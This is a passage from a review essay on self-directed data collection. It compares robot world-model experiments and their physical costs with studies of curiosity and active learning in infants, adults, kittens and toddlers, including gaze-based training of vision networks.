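Zholus and colleagues present the two policies as context because the policies received different instructions and training. Both had received extra training on the Droid recordings, and the researchers suspect that π0.5 failed whenever it was asked to lift an object because verbs such as "lift" are rare in those recordings. If so, the contents of a fixed dataset limited what a robot could do.

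Larger models did better on every task, and in simulation their prediction error fell predictably with the amount of computation used in training. But in the same curves, the error of the largest models appears to be approaching a lower limit on both real and simulated test recordings. Zholus and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, meaning that more computation would not remove it with the same data and training method. It isn't necessarily due to randomness in the world, since the limit fell when they changed the last stage of training so that the models predicted ten steps ahead instead of two, on sharper images. Better data might lower the limit further, but they did not test that.

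Contact with objects was the hardest thing for the models to learn. In simulation, they could move the robot's hand to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but they needed at least about 10²² to push an object towards a target. Self-directed collection might help most with contact, since a curious robot can seek it out. Neither Zholus and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches, and their robots and tasks differ too much for the published figures to be comparable.

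An arm that worked eight hours a night could collect 62 hours of its own data in eight nights, as much as the robot stage of V-JEPA 2 used. Matching RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours would take it more than two years, so one self-directed robot can compete with RoboJEPA only if its hours are much more informative. Even then, it could not match the million hours of video.

### What physical collection costs

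One run of 100 episodes on Zheng and colleagues' silicone arm took about 6.5 hours, or nearly four minutes per episode. They also trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a world model, on the same arm. It learned to reach one fixed target in 20 episodes. When the target changed from episode to episode, it made no progress in 200 episodes, which took 12 hours and produced 40,000 steps.

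The researchers knew of no physical soft robot that had learned such a task in fewer than 100,000 steps, which would take about 30 hours at the same pace. Simulated versions have used 5 to 10 million steps, which would take this arm two to four months of continuous operation.

The design of the experiments let several of these robots avoid resets. The toys on the play mat came to rest by themselves, and a soft arm springs back when the pressure drops. Pinto and colleagues' robot pushed objects towards the middle of the table, which kept them within reach. In PlayWorld, instructions to bring stray objects back had the same effect.

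Such designs limit what a robot can learn, because an arm that must never push a cup off the table won't learn what happens when the cup falls. RECALL depended on resets that only a simulator can provide. Karli and Fitzgerald note that on a real robot, a person would have to intervene during the task or give a demonstration starting from a near-failure that the robot had reached by itself.

**Wear and safety.** Zheng and colleagues list mechanical wear among the reasons that data from physical robots are expensive, but they don't quantify it. In simulation, they penalized large movements by subtracting an amount proportional to the square of each command from the exploration reward. With moderate penalties, SoftAE explored as well as it had without one, while two versions that planned with average or sampled predictions moved cautiously and learned much less. At the highest penalty, some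 SoftAE runs also moved cautiously. Strict limits meant to protect a robot may therefore remove much of the benefit of letting it explore.

A collection program can also include physical limits. When Pinto and colleagues' robot pressed on an object, it pulled its arm back as soon as the pressure passed a threshold. A soft arm can bump into things with less risk, which makes it convenient for exploration, but actions that are safe for it may not be safe for a rigid industrial arm.

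An expert's time may be the most expensive part of a method like RECALL. When an expert demonstrated a recovery from every uncertain moment in an attempt, instead of only the first, the robot succeeded 68.4% of the time, no better than the 72.4% it reached with the smaller set of demonstrations. False alarms from the uncertainty predictor would waste the expert's time, and the robot would go without help it needed whenever the predictor missed an uncertain moment.

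Choosing actions is more useful when each action takes a long time, provided that the choice itself is quick. Suppose a push takes one second and a person takes 15 seconds to put the block back. In the table-edge example, the 2,000 random pushes would then take almost nine hours and the ten chosen pushes less than three minutes. If the robot also needed 16 seconds to plan each push, as V-JEPA 2 does for an action, a chosen push would take twice as long as a random one. Choosing would then save time only if it cut the number of pushes by more than half.

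## Experiments with infants, children, adults and animals

Infants and young animals collect their own experience long before anyone teaches them, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well they do it. Many experiments record what a learner chooses to look at or practise. These experiments can show that the choices are informative, but not that choosing improved the learning, because someone given the same material might have learned just as much. Testing whether choosing helps requires controlling the material, for example by giving a yoked partner exactly what the chooser picked.

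### What infants choose to look at

Infants of seven or eight months can't do much with objects, but they can choose when to stop looking at them. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants of this age a series of patterned boxes on a screen. Each box opened and closed repeatedly, revealing either a toy or nothing. The first opening always revealed a toy. After that, the researchers set the chance of a toy separately for each box, from 0% to 100%. A trial ended when the infant looked away for one second.

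To measure how surprising each opening was, they used a model of an ideal observer that counts past outcomes, starting with one imaginary sighting of each. If the toy has appeared ten times in a row, the model gives an 11/12 probability that it will appear again. Another appearance then carries 0.13 bits of information, and an empty box carries 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely to do so at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. The pattern was weak with one box, only just reaching statistical significance, and stronger in a group of 30 infants who watched scenes with three boxes.

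This preference for moderately surprising events would keep an infant from wasting time on a box that never changes, but it would do less to keep the infant from watching noise. If a toy appears at random half the time, every opening carries about one bit of information, close to the level infants prefer, however long they watch. Kidd and colleagues also left open whether the preference makes infants learn faster or better.

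Information gain falls towards zero once there is nothing left to learn, so a learner that follows it would eventually leave the random box. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, tested whether eight-month-olds follow information gain. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then reappeared in one of four quadrants, up to 15 times in a row. Depending on the sequence, it reappeared in the most likely quadrant 100%, 80% or 60% of the time.

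*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate information gain. Before the first trial, the shape has a 25% chance of appearing in each quadrant. If it appears at the top left, an ideal learner might raise that quadrant's probability to 40% and lower the others to 20%, an information gain of about 0.08 bits. If the shape keeps appearing there and then turns up somewhere else on the eleventh trial, that event carries 3.8 bits of surprise but only about 0.03 bits of information gain, because one exception barely changes what the learner should expect next.

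Infants looked longer when they could gain more information and tended to look away when there was no more to gain. When de Boer and colleagues repeated the analysis with more infants, information gain still predicted looking time and surprise did not, though infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable. The infants had also learned where the shape was likely to appear, since their eyes reached it 180 milliseconds sooner when it appeared in the likely quadrant. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* describes a task in which the first trials of every sequence were the most informative. Over several sequences, infants learned to give less weight to the later trials.

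To look for a long-term benefit, De Boer and colleagues also gave 60 of the children an intelligence test at three and a half. Their preregistered linear analysis found no relation between an infant's sensitivity to information gain and later IQ. A more flexible curve, which they adopted before analysing the data, explained 22% of the variation in IQ, but the relation appeared only in the 20 children with the highest sensitivity. Even a firm correlation would leave open whether informative looking raised the children's IQ or some other difference between the children caused both. None of these studies showed one infant the events that another had chosen to watch.

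In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson measured learning more directly. Some eleven-month-olds saw a toy appear to pass through a wall or hover without support, while others saw it behave normally. Those who had seen the impossible event were better at learning that the toy made a particular sound. They also explored the toy more, tending to bang the one that had passed through the wall and drop the one that had hovered. Because the experimenters decided which infants saw the impossible events, the comparison is good evidence that surprise prepares infants to learn, but it doesn't show that infants learn more when they choose the events themselves.

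### What adults choose to practise

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) showed 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a flame, determined the answer. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and a third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, people made 250 more, choosing a family before each guess.

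The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. These people spent 37% of their time on the random family, compared with 23% for the 186 who were not given this goal. Even so, 88 of them (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 (28%) of the others. People who chose tasks of intermediate difficulty had the best results.

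Ten and colleagues then fitted each person's choices with a model that combined two quantities from the last 15 guesses in a family: the share of correct answers and the change in that share, a simple measure of learning progress. The combined model fitted better than a model with either quantity alone for 71% of those who expected a test and 74% of the rest. Among people whose choices mostly followed progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those mostly drawn to whatever they got wrong most often.

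That gap is weaker evidence for learning progress as a strategy than it looks, because the experimenters didn't assign the strategies. A person who quickly spots the two-feature rule will make progress on that family, stay with it, and then appear progress-driven in the model. The measure of progress is also noisy. When somebody guesses at random, the difference between the success rates in the two halves of a 15-guess window has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so the random family will often seem to offer progress. A yoked group, with each person given someone else's sequence of monsters, could have shown whether following progress caused the better results.

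Other experiments also suggest that adults notice their own progress, but they don't always choose the most informative data. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. Novelty also influenced where they went next. By contrast, Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, found that people preferred unpredictable options to informative ones. Machines driven by prediction-error curiosity make the same mistake. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer items that help them decide between two possibilities to items that are uncertain across all the possibilities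 at once. This strategy may be less efficient in theory, but it is easier to keep track of.

### The same examples for a chooser and a partner

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) also reports a yoked experiment on adults, who learned to sort shapes into two categories. The shapes varied in size and in the angle of a line. Some people designed each shape and then saw its category. Others saw shapes that the researchers had picked, and a yoked group saw the exact sequence that another participant had designed.

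Markant and Gureckis expected people who chose their examples to have an advantage even over people who saw the same shapes, because people choose examples to test their own ideas. Suppose Anna suspects that shapes wider than 5 cm belong to category A. She tries one of 4.9 cm and one of 5.1 cm, and if they belong to different categories, she has confirmed her idea. Ben sees the same two shapes but suspects that the angle of the line matters. If both shapes have the same angle, he can infer that something else matters, but he has to drop his own idea before he can use that information.

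Whether choosing helped depended on the structure of the categories. When a single feature separated them, people who selected their own examples learned more than those who received examples, including the yoked group. When people had to combine size and angle, selecting gave no such advantage. One likely reason is that people tend to try one-feature rules first, so their tests are informative only when the true rule is that simple. Similarly, the table-edge robot's method of halving its interval worked only because the robot already knew that a single threshold separated the falls from the stays.

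MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, replicated the advantage of choosing examples over watching them. They then had some people watch a block of examples before choosing their own, and others do the reverse. Those who watched first learned more, probably because watching gave them a rough idea of the categories, which made their own tests more useful. This supports combining passive and active learning in that order, much as Hansen and Wang pretrained their world model on recordings before sending an agent to look for the model's weaknesses.

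### Kittens in a carousel, infants in mittens

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment, the model for the tandem game-playing agents, used ten pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in darkness. The researchers put each pair in a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around a central post, while the other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end of a pivoting arm. Whenever the first kitten moved or turned, the arm moved the gondola in the same way. Both kittens therefore saw much the same stripes go by, but only the first controlled the movement.

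The kittens that had walked later stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. Their passive partners generally failed these tests. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, however, the partners also passed, so the passive hours had not done permanent damage.

Critics have questioned what the passive kittens lacked. They could still move their heads and legs, but trying to walk did not change what they saw. They may have learned that vision has little to do with their own movements, and so ignored it in the tests. The tests also measured actions guided by sight, so a kitten might have seen the drop without knowing how to respond to it. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues found that dark-reared kittens could learn to avoid a drop without walking around, if they had something interesting to watch, such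 as moving toy cars. This suggests that boredom explained part of the original gap, rather than the lack of self-produced movement.

The drum also had the same stripes all the way round, so the walking kitten could not seek out a more informative view. The experiment therefore tests the link between moving and seeing, but offers little evidence about selecting data.

The "sticky mittens" studies let three-month-olds, who are usually too young to grasp, pick up toys. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave the infants Velcro-covered mittens, so that a toy stuck to the mitten when an infant swiped at it. After about two weeks of short daily sessions, these infants engaged more with objects than untrained infants did. But the untrained infants had not had the extra play, so the difference could have come from practice with toys in general. In 2010, Klaus Libertus and Needham added a passive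 group, whose parents moved the toys and touched them to the infants' hands. Only the infants who had used the sticky mittens reached more afterwards.

In a later study, Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and colleagues (2015) compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones and did not find that the sticky ones helped infants learn to reach. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the groups are small and infants change quickly at this age even without training.

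### Movement, attention or choice

An active learner may do better than a passive one for several reasons unrelated to better data. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, note that control lets people focus on information they don't yet have and reach information that watching would never provide, but that it may also simply help them take in and remember the material. It helps to separate these three explanations when interpreting the experiments above.

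According to the motor feedback explanation, a learner that moves can compare the movement with the change it causes. This predicts a benefit mainly for skills that connect seeing with doing, such as placing a paw. The movements have to vary, but they don't have to be well chosen. Held and Hein's result fits this explanation well.

Passive learners may do worse because they are bored and pay less attention. If so, those with a reason to pay attention should catch up, as Walk's kittens did. Attention is a less convincing explanation of Markant and Gureckis's result, because greater alertness should have helped people learn both kinds of category, although it may be more useful for finding simple rules.

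Choosing data may help because the learner can pick data about what they don't know. If so, the advantage should depend on the learner's current beliefs and on the structure of the problem, as it did in the category experiment, and it should shrink when someone with different beliefs receives the same data.

Machines allow a cleaner comparison in one respect. Both of Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem networks trained on every batch, so boredom could not explain the gap in their performance. A robot's recordings can also include its motor commands, whereas a kitten in a gondola had no access to its partner's.

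Infants also learn a good deal by watching. Dupoux and colleagues cite work in which six-month-olds could distinguish between individual faces of both humans and monkeys, but by nine months had specialised in human ones. They did this without being trained to, and without needing to act on faces. Children learning to walk, by contrast, roll, crawl and wobble before they find a mature gait, rather than beginning by copying how others move. If the same division holds for machines, acting should matter more for a model that must control a body than for one that only has to recognise things.

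### What toddlers see

Infants' bodies shape the data they learn from, even when infants don't choose it deliberately. Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, review recordings from head cameras and eye trackers worn by infants. What infants see changes as their motor skills develop, so they see a different, narrow set of images at each age. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) examined infants' views of eight common categories at mealtimes. Infants see a few individual objects, such as their own cup, far more often than any others, and from many distances and angles. Yet within their first year they begin to apply a few common names to examples they have never seen.

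Toddlers see a few objects from many angles, whereas machine-learning collections usually have thousands of different cups and one photograph of each. To find out whether a toddler's view makes good training data, Sven Bambach and colleagues (2018) recorded toddlers and their parents playing together with the same 24 toys. They trained networks to name the toys, using labelled images from either the toddlers' or the parents' cameras. The networks trained on the toddlers' images recognised the toys better. Toddlers hold toys close to their faces, so one object fills the view, and their images also showed the toys from more unusual angles. However, the networks needed labels, which toddlers mostly don't get.

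In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from this stage and added eye movements. They used the same recordings of 38 toddlers, aged 12 to 24 months, who each played with a parent for about 12 minutes. A head camera filmed a 72-degree-wide view while an eye tracker recorded where in that view the wearer was looking. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the researchers cropped a square 128 pixels (about 14 degrees) wide around each gaze point. This produced 559,522 training images from the toddlers.

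Their network used the contrastive method, but it matched frames close together in time instead of two altered copies of one frame. By default, it paired successive frames, 1/30 of a second apart. If a toddler turns a toy truck while looking at it, the front and side of the truck appear in quick succession, so the network learns to treat them as the same thing. If the toddler's eyes jump from the truck to a ball, the network wrongly learns to treat the truck and the ball as similar. The method therefore works best when the gaze stays on one object for a while.

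They compared the real gaze with two controls. For one, they kept the square fixed at each person's average gaze position, so that only head movements changed what it showed. For the other, they placed the square at a random position in every frame. After the self-supervised training, they trained a simple classifier with labels to name the 24 toys. The table gives its accuracy with the toddlers' recordings, where guessing would score about 4%:

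| Position of the square | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 240 pixels | 480 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler's gaze | 83.1% | 86.3% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Fixed at average gaze position | 82.2% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| Random | 70.1% | 73.6% | 69.4% | 58.9% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise a gain of about eight points, from 78.4% with a wide view that ignored eye movements to 86.3% with a narrow one that followed them. Most of the gain came from narrowing the view. Shrinking the square from 480 to 128 pixels while keeping it fixed in place added 5.4 points, and making it follow the eyes added another 2.5. The toddlers had already done much of the selecting by turning their heads and holding toys in front of them.

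The random control is a weaker comparison than it appears, because a square that jumps to a new place 30 times a second breaks up the sequence on which the training method depends. Its low scores therefore partly reflect a mismatch with the method. The test also somewhat favours the gaze-based networks, because its pictures were themselves crops around the points where people had been looking at a toy. All the pictures showed the same 24 toys, so the experiment did not test whether the networks could recognise a new kind of truck.

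The toddlers' recordings produced better networks than the parents' mainly when a separate network was trained on each person's session. With everyone's data pooled, accuracy was 86.3% for toddlers' gaze and 85.1% for parents' gaze, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. When Yu and colleagues paired frames up to 1.5 seconds apart, the networks trained on toddlers' recordings improved, while longer gaps only made those trained on parents' recordings worse. The researchers attribute this to how long people looked at a toy in their hands, the only measure of looking on which toddlers and parents differed significantly. Across individuals, longer looks were associated with higher accuracy.

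### Adult gaze and a child's video

Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025), in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, applied the idea to a much larger collection, about 3,600 hours of video from head cameras worn by 931 people. Only 45 hours came with recorded gaze, so they trained a model on those hours to predict where people were looking in the rest. They then trained a network on 64 million frames, again teaching it to produce similar features for frames close in time.

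They made two comparisons, with somewhat different settings, by training simple classifiers on the networks' features. The table gives average accuracy over groups of standard tests:

| Test | Whole view | Gaze crop | | Centre crop | Gaze crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of object | 46.3% | 47.1% | | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| Ten kinds of object | 75.6% | 75.1% | | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Similar kinds, such as car models | 33.8% | 37.9% | | 37.8% | 38.4% |
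| Particular objects in new settings | 64.7% | 67.6% | | 62.8% | 67.0% |

Cropping helped the networks most in telling apart similar kinds of object, but more than half of that average gain came from a single test on pet breeds. Cropping around the predicted gaze instead of the centre of the picture added less than a point on three of the four groups of tests. The gain was larger for recognising particular objects, but it came mostly from one dataset. The gaze predictor was biased towards the centre, so its crops resembled those of the control, which may have hidden some of the benefit of real eye movements. Smaller crops made the networks worse at recognising scenes, because a close-up leaves out most of the scene.

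Unedited video from a child's viewpoint may be more useful for training than earlier results implied. Lin and colleagues' models (see the section on noisy streams) performed near chance after being trained to link words to infants' video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) left out language and trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. The network saw one full frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, from up to 450 milliseconds later, and had to predict the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show how things have moved.

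This training lets researchers query the network without labels. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and have the network predict the resulting picture. The parts that move with the patch belong to the cup. In the same way, the network judged with more than 90% accuracy which of two points was farther away, given views from two positions. It also did nearly perfectly on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. V-JEPA 2's method did nearly as well on those tests when trained on its designers' large data collection, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's video. How much a model gains from a child's experience therefore depends heavily on what it is trained to predict.

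A network trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child did about as well as the one trained on recordings from all 34 children. Showing it that child's recordings in order of age, with some shuffling within five minutes, half an hour or a day, made little difference. Martinović and colleagues got a worse result with their walk through London, although the two groups tested different abilities.

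The experiment gives no evidence that the children's choices made their video especially good training material. The same network did somewhat better overall when trained on about 670 hours of varied web clips. Many different people chose what to film in those clips, so the experiment compares one kind of human selection with another. To test the effect of the children's own selection, researchers would need footage from a camera that moved through the same homes without a child directing it.

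### What such networks can show about children

A network trained on a toddler's recording is a yoked learner, because it learns from data the toddler chose. If it acquires an ability, that ability can be learned from a child's experience with the given method, which is evidence against the claim that children must be born with it. Researchers can also train networks on different recordings, as Yu and colleagues did with toddlers and parents, to measure which features of the data help.

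Aw and colleagues' results can't show that children learn by the same method as their network. The network's internal features predicted brain activity in people and monkeys about as well after training on children's video as after training on a larger video collection. But many networks with different training methods also predict brain activity, so the match is weak evidence about how a child's brain learns. Aw and colleagues also built the procedures for querying the network by hand, and suggest that evolution could have supplied children with something similar.

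The networks also start with no experience, while the youngest toddler in Yu and colleagues' study had a year of it, so what the toddlers chose to look at may not suit the networks.

None of these networks controls where it looks, and both groups name that as a next step. Yu and colleagues want a model of what drives toddlers' eye movements, and Aw and colleagues suggest training a policy that chooses actions and comparing it with the head and hand movements in their recordings. Such a model could learn while controlling a simulated toddler's gaze, and a yoked copy could learn from the same images without controlling the gaze. If the copy did equally well, the benefit of a toddler's gaze would come from the images it produces, and a machine could get that benefit from the recordings alone.
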